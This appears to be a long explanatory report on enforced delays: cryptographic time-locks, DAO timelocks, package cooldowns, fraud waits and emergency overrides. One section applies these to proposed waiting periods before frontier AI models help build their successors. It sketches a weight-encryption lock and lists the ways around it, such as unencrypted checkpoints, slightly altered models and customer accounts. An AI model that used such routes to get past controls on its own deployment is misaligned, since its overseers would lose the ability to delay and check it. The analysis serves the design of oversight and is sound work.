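| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
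| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the 60 to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might gain less time. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock's numbers come from the same group's model, so they are not independent confirmation.

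A wait has a limited effect because research doesn't stop. It carries on with the best model that has already finished its wait, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that capability C grows in proportion to the capability of the model doing the work. With a wait of L days, that model is L days old:

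dC/dt = r · C(t − L)

If capability would double every 60 days without a waiting period, a 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 69 days and a 60-day wait lengthens it to 94. If capability would double every 360 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 400. In both cases, the 60-day wait adds five or six weeks per doubling. The total delay therefore depends on how many doublings lie ahead, which is consistent with Lifland's later milestone moving further than the earlier one.

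Gould and Bostock note that none of the modelled waits provides Amodei's "extra year or two". In their results, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Each day of a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.6 days, so the delay per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer, and a one-year delay would probably require more than 174 days.

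### Useful, too short, or too costly

Lifland considers the 14-day experiment worthwhile, partly because it gives a company practice. It may also do more than the six-week pretraining delay, which happens only once and leaves other research running. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* rates caps on computing as about as good as lags or slightly better, and describes a combination of the two as ideal. Caps slow research immediately, while lags have more effect later.

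Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, the six waits add up to 84 days. Häggström calls even this optimistic, since it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

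Fourteen days is also short for safety testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Fourteen days include only ten business days. METR's active work on testing OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks. Anthropic hasn't tied its wait to the completion of any tests, but outsiders have little chance to object if a wait ends before the usual tests do.

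In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no model should help build its successor until customers have used it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to put in charge of making the next one, and that public use would reveal faults. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, also wants to limit internal research to released models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its filters against misuse, so such a rule would stop its own researchers from using those models too.

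Companies object that whoever waits falls behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes this gap to competitive pressure, including from investors. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its rivals do.

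The benefit and the drawback of a wait are hard to separate because both come from slowing the company's progress. If Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days held for a company that waited alone, the company would lose a large part of a two- or three-month lead, and the world would gain those days only if no rival overtook it. A law that bound every US company would mostly solve this problem within the country. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that the US seems able to tolerate a slowdown.

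### What a technical lock might look like

Could a system enforce such a wait? Wang's hash filing would supply one piece. The rest of the design below is an inference from tools that people built for other purposes:

1. When training ends, software encrypts the weights under a new random key and files the hash of the encrypted file with an auditor.
2. The software splits the key among five outside organisations, any three of which can rebuild it. The developer gets no share.
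3. The developer erases every readable copy of the weights.
4. During the wait, the key holders release the key only to machines whose attestation shows that they run approved testing software and nothing else.
5. After X days, they release it for general use.

The encryption itself would be easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A processor that encrypts a gigabyte per second would finish in about 33 minutes.

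A lock that depends only on time would be simpler, because no committee would have to meet. The developer could encrypt the key to a drand round 403,200 rounds, or 14 days, ahead. But that would also lock out the safety testers, who need the model during the wait, and rule out Wang's emergency exception. Somebody therefore has to decide who gets the key early.

The design would also help protect against theft, because a thief who copied the encrypted file could not use the weights without the key. METR worries about the theft of stored weights, and Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to simulate cyberattacks to test how well companies guard them.

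### Copies, checkpoints and outputs

The scheme is weakest before the weights are encrypted. A chip can calculate only with readable numbers, so during training the weights are unencrypted in the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software regularly saves checkpoints in case of a crash. Anyone who copies a checkpoint has the model without needing the key. The developer can't prove that it erased every checkpoint, just as the setter of a time-lock puzzle can't prove that they erased p and q.

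To close this gap, the lock would have to be in place before training starts. The whole training run would take place on attested machines that write checkpoints only in encrypted form. The owner of such machines may be able to forge their attestations, so the developer shouldn't have physical access to them. A cloud company could run them instead, and an early release would then need the company's cooperation. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the technical tools for verifying what AI data centres are doing aren't ready for use.

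Slightly different versions of the same model are also a problem. Running one more training step or compressing the weights to save memory changes the hash completely, although the model behaves almost as before. Blocking a list of forbidden hashes would therefore be useless, and a loading program would have to accept only hashes that had completed their wait. Under that rule, a developer who repaired a small fault on day 13 would have to restart the wait. Wang mentions starting the clock instead at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one, but no hash can measure similarity, so a person or a test would have to judge it.

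Frequent filing reduces the problem. A developer that files one checkpoint a day always has one that is X days old and cleared for use. Its usable model stays X days behind the newest one, and a late repair delays only the repaired version. Under Anthropic's pledge, the wait starts after training, and the sentence Häggström quotes doesn't mention checkpoints from the weeks before. If the pledge doesn't cover those, researchers could work with a nearly finished model until the day its wait begins.

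A lock on a model's weights cannot control the text and code the model has already produced, which anyone can copy and use to train a successor. SB 27 therefore also restricts the use of the model's output. But if customers can use the model during the waiting period, the developer's own researchers can too, through customer accounts. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research. Patel's aim is to keep foreign rivals from using the models for that research, but such refusals would also make customer accounts less useful to the developer's researchers.

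### What counts as use

Amodei and Wang draw the line in different places, which affects how much a machine could enforce. Anthropic's pledge concerns research "aimed at" better capabilities. The same model may write both a billing program and a tool for filtering training data, and the loading program can't detect the purpose of either. In June, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase (Fortune, 2026). If a new model is allowed to do this work during the wait, much of that work will indirectly help develop the next model.

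Wang's rule, which forbids every internal use except safety testing, is better suited to a technical lock. The approved software could run a fixed set of tests on separate machines with no connection to the company's code. But some of the most important tests measure how well a model can do AI research, so testers must have it do that research, which may produce useful results. Work on making a model safer can also resemble work on making it more capable, since both may involve writing training data, running experiments and adjusting the weights.

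Logs could cover some of what the lock misses. In the full version of their proposal for caps on computing, Dean and Larsen would have companies record which model ran on which chips, for how long, for whom and for what type of work, and have auditors check the records. They suggest using the same logs to verify deployment lags. They say the basic method isn't robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That might be acceptable for a cap, where small errors matter little, but it is less reassuring for a ban on using one particular model, because 6% of 100,000 chips is 6,000, enough to run many copies of it.

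People outside the company also can't confirm that the model in a safety report is the one they are using, as Audrey Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers publish hashes for each component. Attested machines could report the hash of the weights they had loaded, and anyone could compare it with the auditor's list. That would expose an unregistered model on those machines, but not a readable copy running on a machine that doesn't report its hash.

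## How delays are defeated

People who want to end a wait early usually start with whatever they already have, so it helps to classify attackers by what they hold rather than by who they are. For example, an AI developer that has kept an unencrypted copy of its model doesn't have to break the encryption on the time-locked copy.

### What an attacker might hold

| The attacker holds | Effect on the wait | Designs at risk |
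|---|---|---|
| Faster computers | Shortens it by some factor | Puzzles, VDFs |
| A trapdoor | Ends it at once | Puzzles, VDFs |
| The hardware itself | Exposes whatever the hardware protects | Secure devices, AI chips, ordinary servers |
| Shares of a key | Ends it, or stops it from ever ending | Key-holder groups |
| Control of the clock | Moves the end date | Devices, servers, cloud storage |
| Authority over the parameters | Changes the length, the key holders or the software | Nearly all, except a puzzle already in circulation |
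| Power over someone who has one of these | The same as that person could achieve | Any design that someone can override |

Designers of puzzles and VDFs must guess how much faster an attacker's computers might be. Medley and colleagues point out that designers seem to pick this figure arbitrarily because they lack benchmarks. A trapdoor is a greater threat than faster hardware because it removes the wait entirely. Medley and colleagues cite a proof, valid in a simplified model of computation, that anyone who found a shortcut through a time-lock puzzle could use it to factor the puzzle's modulus, n. An attacker without special hardware would therefore do better to steal the factors from whoever generated them.

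Someone authorized to set the minimum delay, appoint key holders or sign software updates can end a wait as part of their normal work. This authority is easy to overlook because using it doesn't require breaking anything.

Courts, employers and robbers can all pressure people to hand over secrets. Splitting a key into shares held in several countries makes it harder for any one court to collect enough of them. Pressure achieves nothing if nobody has anything to hand over, but an attacker who doesn't believe that may still apply it. If a puzzle's setter has no way to prove that they erased the primes p and q, they can't prove it to a robber.

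Some attackers want to prevent a release or stop a system from starting. According to Medley and colleagues, a single dishonest participant can halt the ceremony that generates n for a VDF. The others can expel that participant and start again, but an attacker who controls many participants can halt the ceremony repeatedly.

One party may control several of these. The operator of the shared computing facility has the machines, sets their clocks, signs the rule files and employs the administrators. If the operator loses control of the clocks, it still has the machines, the rule files and the administrators.

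### Delaying knowledge and delaying action

A puzzle or a group of key holders can keep people from reading a message, but can't stop anyone from acting on what they already know. A timelock contract or a secure device can block an action, but only inside the system it controls.

A designer can delay an action by making it depend on a secret that stays hidden for a set time. For example, if new software can't read a facility's data without a key, hiding the key for 30 days also delays the software. This fails if someone already has the key or can read the data without it.

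### Copies outside the lock

A lock on information protects only the copies inside it. It doesn't cover backups, drafts, stray copies of a model's weights, or the memory of whoever wrote a locked message. Inspecting the lock doesn't reveal these other copies, and nobody can prove that none exist. Adding key holders or lengthening the puzzle wouldn't protect them either.

Creating the secret inside the lock helps, because nobody ever has a readable copy. The members of the League of Entropy did this by generating their secret key in separate shares. But this method can't work for a rule file or a sealed bid, because the author has to know what it says.

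### A second path to the same result

A time-lock usually delays only one way of carrying out an action, so *Systematizing DAO Governance* recommends checking whether some other privileged person can change or bypass the path from approval to execution.

Often someone can bypass the delay. Half of the 48 DAOs studied in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* vote outside the blockchain and rely on a trusted party, usually a small group with shared keys, to carry out the result. The vote doesn't technically bind that party. In all but two of these DAOs, the trusted party certifies and executes a decision in a single transaction, with no wait between the two steps.

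Some legal rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ansari describes four ways to get around such a limit: improving an existing model with a small amount of extra training, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computation when the model runs. These would also work against a waiting period that depended on the same limit.

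Suppose the lock at the shared computing facility covers the price list. A 25% price rise would have to wait 30 days. But if the operator slowed the machines by 20%, users would immediately pay 25% more for the same work, with no change to the price list.

Designers can block the ways around a delay that they think of, one at a time. A written rule can forbid the result, however someone brings it about, but then a person has to judge what counts as that result. For example, if the rule forbids raising a price before the delay ends, someone has to decide whether providing slower machines for the same price counts as a price rise.

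### Starting the clock early

A waiting period is supposed to give people time to respond to a decision. If someone can start the period before making the decision, they can let it expire first and then act without warning.

Lawmakers can defeat a delay by starting the clock on one text and then replacing it with another. Hawaii's constitution requires a bill to pass three readings in each house on separate days. In 2018 the state Senate gave three readings to a bill about reporting on reoffending by former prisoners. The House then replaced the bill's contents with a requirement for hurricane shelters. The Senate read the new version only once, but the state argued that the earlier readings counted because the bill still had the same number and title. Writing for a three-to-two majority in *League of Women Voters of Honolulu v. State of Hawaiʻi*, Nakayama (2021) held that the readings must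 start again if an amendment makes a bill unrelated to its original purpose.

A hash commitment prevents such swaps because a changed text has a new hash and must wait again. It is stricter than the Hawaiian rule, since even correcting a typo restarts the waiting period.

But a hash doesn't help when someone files several texts and later chooses among them. Under US law, company insiders accused of insider trading can defend themselves by showing that they planned the trade before they learned the inside information. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes insiders who set up several overlapping plans and later used inside information to decide which trades to cancel. The SEC worried that insiders could get around a cooling-off period the same way. Its amendments restrict overlapping plans and treat any change to the amount, price or timing of a trade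 as a new plan with a new cooling-off period. Changes to account details don't count.

The facility's operator could likewise queue ten rule files with ten different prices, wait 30 days, and install whichever one it then preferred. An approved action that never expires gives its proposer a similar choice. CodeHawks (2024), a platform for security reviews, published a finding about upgrades that could stay ready indefinitely. A proposer could leave a harmless-looking upgrade pending until other changes made it useful for an attack. The reviewer suggested that unused upgrades expire after 60 days.

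Some systems already make scheduled actions expire. Changes to Aave's Arc market wait two days, and if no one executes them in the following five days, they have to go through governance again. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer timelock, for the Sui blockchain, that fixes the start and end of the execution window when someone schedules the action.

An expiry date doesn't stop an operator from always having a change ready if it can file as often as it likes. With a 30-day wait and a five-day window, it could do this by filing the same change every five days, which would take 73 notices a year. If the operator could have only one change in the queue at a time, it would have one ready for five days out of every 35.

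Approvals that don't expire cause the same trouble, as the theft from Drift showed. Solana's developers have proposed removing the feature that allowed those approvals, with a shutdown planned for 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*). Exchanges and custodians that sign transactions offline would have to change their procedures.

### Notices that nobody reads

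A delay also protects a project only if someone reads the public queue. According to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, the attacker who took over Synthetify first filed more than 20 spam proposals over two months and saw that nobody else voted on any of them. Many members of larger projects are passive too. In recent votes at the DAOs in that survey, members cast an average of only 5% of all voting tokens.

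Repeated proposals can wear people down. The group that won the 2024 vote on Compound's $24 million had already lost two similar votes, and opposition shrank each time. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, when opponents had little time to respond.

Other notices are public but hard to understand. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) points out that people who can't read code have difficulty checking proposals. In a July 2022 attack on the project YAM, the attacker reused the description of an earlier proposal about returning rewards to the organisation. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* reports that the code handed the attacker control of the governance contract.

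Delays work better when someone is responsible for reading the notices and has the power to act on them. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* counts ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring votes. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But one of the successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, could also have been vetoed, and the person with the veto didn't use it. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had nobody in such a role, and nine had no delay between a successful vote and its execution.

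### When the delay holds back the defenders

A delay that applies to every change also delays repairs. Someone who finds a fault in the facility's rules could exploit it for 30 days while the correction waited, and the published correction would reveal the fault to other attackers.

Cancelling an attack can also take too long. OpenZeppelin (2023) found this problem in software that carries Compound's decisions from Ethereum to other networks. Anyone could see a harmful action waiting on the receiving network, but to cancel it Compound would have had to pass and execute another proposal. A proposal that needs three days of voting and two more of waiting can't stop an action due in two days. Compound kept the design, noting that it could cancel the action during an earlier wait on Ethereum.

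In November 2023 the members of Indexed Finance, a project in decline, had narrowly defeated one takeover and feared another. They filed a proposal to move the remaining tokens where nobody, including themselves, could ever reach them. A second attacker filed a takeover proposal a day later. The members didn't have enough votes to defeat it, but their own proposal would take effect first and leave the attacker with nothing. According to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000.

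The members had filed early as much by luck as by judgment. A safer arrangement lets someone cancel an action faster than anyone can carry it out, but whoever can cancel quickly can also block every change, including repairs.

### The 30-day rule change in five designs

Suppose the operator of the shared computing facility publishes a new rule file today, and the users want to be sure it won't take effect for 30 days.

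Putting the file itself in a time-lock puzzle would harm the users, because only the operator would know the new rules. The users could instead put a password in the puzzle and have the loading program require it before installing the file. If they set the puzzle for Fabrot's desktop processor and the operator had an FPGA like Peffers's, the operator would have the password in a day and a half. If the users found a serious mistake on day ten, they couldn't take the puzzle back.

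Five outside organisations could each hold a share of the password, and any three could combine their shares to release it on day 30. Faster hardware wouldn't help the operator get it sooner. If the users found a mistake, three organisations could stop the change by withholding their shares.

With a timelock contract, the operator would queue the file's hash on a blockchain, and a committee of users could cancel the change. But in all three designs, the loading program runs on the operator's machines. An administrator who replaced that program could bypass both the password and the blockchain.

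A secure device that held the key to the users' data would make this harder, because an administrator who replaced the program would lose access to the data. The device could also read the queue on the blockchain, which would add public notice and a way to cancel. But an operator that had kept readable backups could still apply any rules it liked to them.

An administrator could break a written policy in minutes.

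| Design | What measures the time | Who can shorten the wait | Would users notice an early release? | What happens if everyone walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Squarings on the solver's machine | The setter, or anyone with faster hardware or the factors of n | No | It stays shut until someone resumes the computation |
| Key-holder group | The members' calendars | Any three of the five | Not unless a member talks | It stays shut |
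| Blockchain | Timestamps on blocks | Most of the network, or an administrator exempt from the wait | On the ledger, yes; on the servers, no | The change becomes ready on time |
| Secure device | A protected clock or counter | The manufacturer, or an owner who breaks into it | Perhaps not | It stays shut if the power fails |
| Written policy | A calendar | Anyone who can edit the rule file | Only if someone checks | The old rules stay in place |

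Users wouldn't notice an early release from a puzzle or a key-holder group until the new rules affected them. Although the mathematics is public, someone who solves a puzzle early doesn't have to tell anyone, and key holders can combine their shares in private. A higher price would appear on the next bill, but a rule that let the operator read users' files might have no visible effect.

Abandonment is most dangerous when a blockchain contract enforces the delay, because the contract finishes its countdown even if the members of the users' committee have left and nobody is there to cancel the change. If anyone may execute a ready action, an attacker who is still watching can then carry it out. When the delay depends on key holders instead, the change never happens if they all leave.

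The entry for secure devices is "perhaps not" because an owner who breaks into the hardware may also be able to forge its attestations. Inspectors could still look for signs of tampering, as Ansari suggests for AI chips, but they would have to visit the facility.

A delay set by written policy is the easiest to break, but the policy can cover every copy of the data and every alternative path, because a judge can consider the rule's purpose. The Hawaiian legislature argued that it had followed its own procedures, but the court struck down the law more than three years after the governor had signed the bill. A judgment that late would do little for users whose files the operator had already read.

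## How long to wait, and when to allow an override

A delay prevents harm only if someone notices the problem and stops it before the time is up, so its length should depend on how long that takes. Every extra day also delays harmless changes and sometimes an urgent repair.

### A simple model of the best length

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Suppose a queued action is bad with probability f, and a bad action causes a loss L if it takes effect. People need m days on average to notice a bad action and another R days to stop it. Each day of waiting causes a loss c, whether the action is good or bad.

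Assume that detection times are exponential, meaning that a problem nobody has noticed yet is as likely to come to light tomorrow as it was on the first day. A bad action then gets through a delay of D days with probability e^(−(D − R)/m), as long as D is at least R. The expected cost is

fL · e^(−(D − R)/m) + cD

Lengthening the delay pays off until one more day costs as much as the loss it prevents. That happens at

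D = R + m · ln(fL/(cm))

With m = 2 days, R = 1 day, fL = 100,000 and c = 1,000, the fraction is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. The best delay is therefore about 8.8 days.

| Delay | Chance that a bad action gets through | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 day | 100% | 101,000 |
| 3 days | 37% | 39,800 |
| 7 days | 5% | 12,000 |
| 8.8 days | 2% | 10,800 |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 14,200 |
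| 30 days | Almost 0 | 30,000 |

A one-day delay is worse than none here, because stopping a bad action takes a full day even if someone spots it immediately. Waiting 14 days costs only about 3,300 more than the optimum, while waiting three days costs 29,000 more, so a designer who is unsure should choose the longer wait. But if fL were below about 4,700, having no delay would be best.

The best delay depends more on the speed of detection than on the size of the loss. Doubling the detection time adds five days to the delay, while a loss ten times larger adds 4.6. The response time, R, is added in full. If users of the shared computing facility need 20 days to copy their data out, the best delay is 27.8 days, close to the 30 days in their contract.

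Three of the model's assumptions can make its results misleading. The first is that someone would eventually notice every bad action. If one bad action in five is undetectable, the best delay hardly changes (8.4 days), but an expected loss of 20,000 remains however long the delay is. The second is that attackers don't react to the delay, whereas a real attacker could write code that does nothing for the first ten days. The third is that the daily cost of waiting is constant, which is badly wrong when the queued action is a repair to a system under attack.

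### What software packages reveal about detection times

Some of the best data on detection times comes from packages, the ready-made code that developers combine into larger programs. Developers publish packages in registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version, and automatic tools can install it in thousands of projects before anyone looks at it. A cooldown makes these tools ignore any version younger than a set age.

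William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 after examining ten attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had a window of opportunity of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Woodruff suggested waiting seven days.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious versions. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and all those with a known removal time were gone within 2.5 days. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day one. The removal time of the remaining version is unknown.

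These times don't fit the exponential curve. With a median of 3.1 hours, only about one version in 200 should have lasted longer than a day, but at least four of the 41 did. A wait based on the typical case would therefore be too short. The sample also includes only discovered attacks, so it probably leaves out the slowest ones.

Stopping an attack can take as long as noticing it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious versions of the package LiteLLM, which were first reported after 79 minutes. PyPI took another 72 minutes to block them, and by then people had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. For a second package, telnyx, the first report came after an hour and 45 minutes, and the block came nearly two hours after that.

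Popular tools use very different waiting periods. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days outlasts most attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary, but that the wait does little against a backdoor designed to stay dormant.

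Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 64.3% of projects setting their own general delay in Dependabot chose seven days. Probably few of these projects' maintainers calculated that figure. Warnings from automated security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such checker, zizmor, flags by default any delay under seven days.

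Waiting seems to cause little trouble for ordinary updates. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) reports 71 refused downloads in the first twelve days at one company. The ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases, but a developer can usually manage with last week's version.

A cooldown also has to be working. In May 2026 a contributor to the software project Nx installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, although the project had set a seven-day cooldown. According to *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026), the project's version of its installation tool was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it. Trying to install a newly published package would have revealed the fault.

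### Who notices if everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that cooldowns depend on other people getting hurt. Paterson calls those who install new versions immediately "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If they started waiting too, detection might happen later, and everyone would need a longer cooldown.

Woodruff replied that the free ride is mostly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. Brockmeier (2026) covers the exchange in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. The two PyPI attacks partly support each side. Thirteen reports from concerned users exposed the LiteLLM attack, while PyPI credits a pool of trusted reporters for the telnyx block. Nobody knows how quickly scanners would find malware that no one had installed.

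Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new version for a while before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the version in the meantime, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers, who would notice a release they hadn't made. The registry would also enforce the delay for everyone, so each project wouldn't have to configure its own correctly. Woodruff agreed that a registry hold would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

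### Waits against coached fraud

In some frauds the person who needs to notice the problem is the one asking for the change. A scammer phones, claims that the victim's savings or family are in danger, and talks them through switching off their phone's protections. In August 2026 Google began to roll out a procedure, designed to interrupt such calls, for Android users who want to install apps from developers it hasn't verified. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, lists the steps:

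1. Turn on developer mode in the settings.
2. Confirm that nobody is coaching you.
3. Restart the phone, which ends any call or remote connection.
4. Wait one day, then confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

Banks use similar waits. Since October 2024, UK rules have let a bank hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, and banks in Singapore wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital security token.

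Here the detection time is how long a frightened person takes to calm down or talk to someone they trust. A night's sleep is a reasonable guess, but Forsythe argues from how scams work, not from measurements of how many victims change their minds. A scammer can also call back the next day, and a victim who still believes the story will complete the last step.

### Compound's unanimous nine-day wait

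On 29 September 2021, an approved change to the lending project Compound took effect with an error that caused it to pay some users far too many of its COMP tokens. NewsBTC quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments. Any change required seven days of review, voting and delay.

According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, Compound's process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. The faulty change had gone through the same process, but nobody caught the error in time.

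About 490,000 COMP, worth some $150 million, was at risk. CoinMarketCap reported that by 3 October users had taken 354,000 COMP and returned 117,000, leaving Compound about $74 million short. The first proposed fix, which Compound lists as cancelled on 6 October, would have suspended all rewards and disrupted outside applications that relied on them. A more careful repair passed with 1,037,107 votes in favour and none against, and took effect on 8 October.

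The extra days may have led to a better repair, but they were expensive, and nobody had a reason to want them. Everyone could see the money leaving, and every vote was in favor of stopping it.

### When the patch is the urgent change

Delaying new software also delays security patches. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, warned of two critical flaws and promised fixes for the next day. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the flaws to run malicious code on a server without logging in.

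Some attackers already knew about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon traced one attempt back to 17 October, and quotes a PHP developer as saying that upgrading was the only real remedy. A site that held every update for seven days would have been exposed until 28 October.

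In July, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its patch came out (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026). That is about half the median time it took to remove the malicious packages in Santos-Grueiro's sample. No single waiting period is long enough to expose a typical malicious release and short enough for a patch like this one. WordPress used a fast path instead and forced the update onto affected sites (Wordfence, *wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026).

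Most flaws are less urgent. A commenter on Brockmeier's article pointed out that if attackers reach only 1% of sites a day, an ordinary site can often risk waiting a week. But a difficulty raised in the same discussion is that most users can't tell which patches are urgent.

### Four ways to shorten a wait

Designers can keep a long wait for ordinary changes and still leave a way to deal with emergencies. Here is how four common arrangements would have applied to the two cases:

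| Arrangement | Compound's error | PHP's flaws | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop but not to start | Ends the payments within minutes | Takes the site offline | Freeze a service or trap users' money |
| Faster path with more signatures | Installs the repair once enough people sign | Works if the signers respond within hours | Trick, bribe or hack the signers |
| Exception now, review later | Installs the repair at once | Installs the patch at once | Do irreversible harm before the review |
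| Tighten at once, loosen slowly | Ends the payments, if that counts as tightening | Doesn't help, because new code could do anything | Call a lockout of users a safety measure |

The power to stop a system is the safest to grant, because a thief who obtains it can't take anything. Stopping a system can still do damage, so the power should expire after a few days unless a larger group renews it. Taking websites offline was the emergency measure available before the PHP patches arrived, and *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) describes how widely owners used it.

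After Compound's error, the newsletter Tally suggested a fast track with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. The security councils of rollups are a permanent form of this arrangement. Requiring more approvals doesn't help if an attacker can obtain them all in the same way. Beanstalk's attacker did so by buying votes with a loan.

Exceptions are easier to review when they are narrow. In a trial feature of Cargo, Rust's package manager, a developer who needs a new version early has to name it exactly, and the tool records the choice in a file that colleagues can check. Nesbitt would like a shared, funded service to review urgent fixes, so that each project doesn't have to work out its own exceptions. In Wang's proposal for AI models, an outside body would confirm or revoke each early release. Removing a bad package after a later review doesn't recover any passwords it has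 already stolen.

Android follows the fourth arrangement. A user can switch off the permission for unverified apps immediately, but switching it on takes a day. Android Authority reports a ten-minute grace period for people who switch it off and change their minds. The shared computing facility could likewise cut a price immediately but wait 30 days to raise one.

Since no program can reliably tell whether new code is safer than old code, package tools rely on an outside signal. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex can each lift the wait when someone publishes a security advisory. Hex does this if the installed version has a warning or its publisher has withdrawn it. One commenter on Brockmeier's article objected that anyone can get an official vulnerability number, so an attacker could use one to hurry a malicious release through. Another replied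 that few attackers would want to draw that much attention to their release.

### The case for leaving it to people

Whoever sets an enforced delay decides in advance that waiting will be better than acting, though the people who later face the situation will know more about it. John Locke argued in 1689 that because lawmakers can't foresee everything, rulers must be able to act without the law and occasionally against it. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Compound's members could see the harm being done and agreed on how to stop it, but their own rules made them wait.

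Enforced waiting also harms people, most of all in emergencies, which its designer understood least. Most people who run systems are honest, and a typical organisation will probably face more urgent repairs than attempted betrayals, so a lock designed to prevent betrayal can do more harm than the betrayal would. A manager who waives a wait for a bad reason can lose their job or end up in court, but when a program blocks a vital repair, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and the people who chose the rule may have left years ago. On this view, the sensible course is to choose trustworthy people, record what they do and let them decide.

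Overrides are risky because a delay is often meant to guard against the poor judgment of the same people who would decide whether to lift it. If they can use the override while under pressure, they will be pushed to use it. A coached victim sincerely believes there is an emergency, and a company that fears losing a race will find good reasons to make an exception for its current model. Forsythe writes that scammers "rely on manufactured urgency", and any attacker who knows about an emergency procedure has a reason to stage an emergency.

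Exceptions can also become routine. Santos-Grueiro studied a related security check, which refuses package versions that have weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. Of 4,516 public projects that had turned it on, 37.1% had listed exceptions. Most of these exceptions weren't made in a panic, and 994 projects had exempted a legitimate security fix that the check wrongly refused. But 290 projects had exempted entire packages. A project that exempted all versions of the popular package axios to get a genuine update would also have accepted the version that an attacker published in March 2026.

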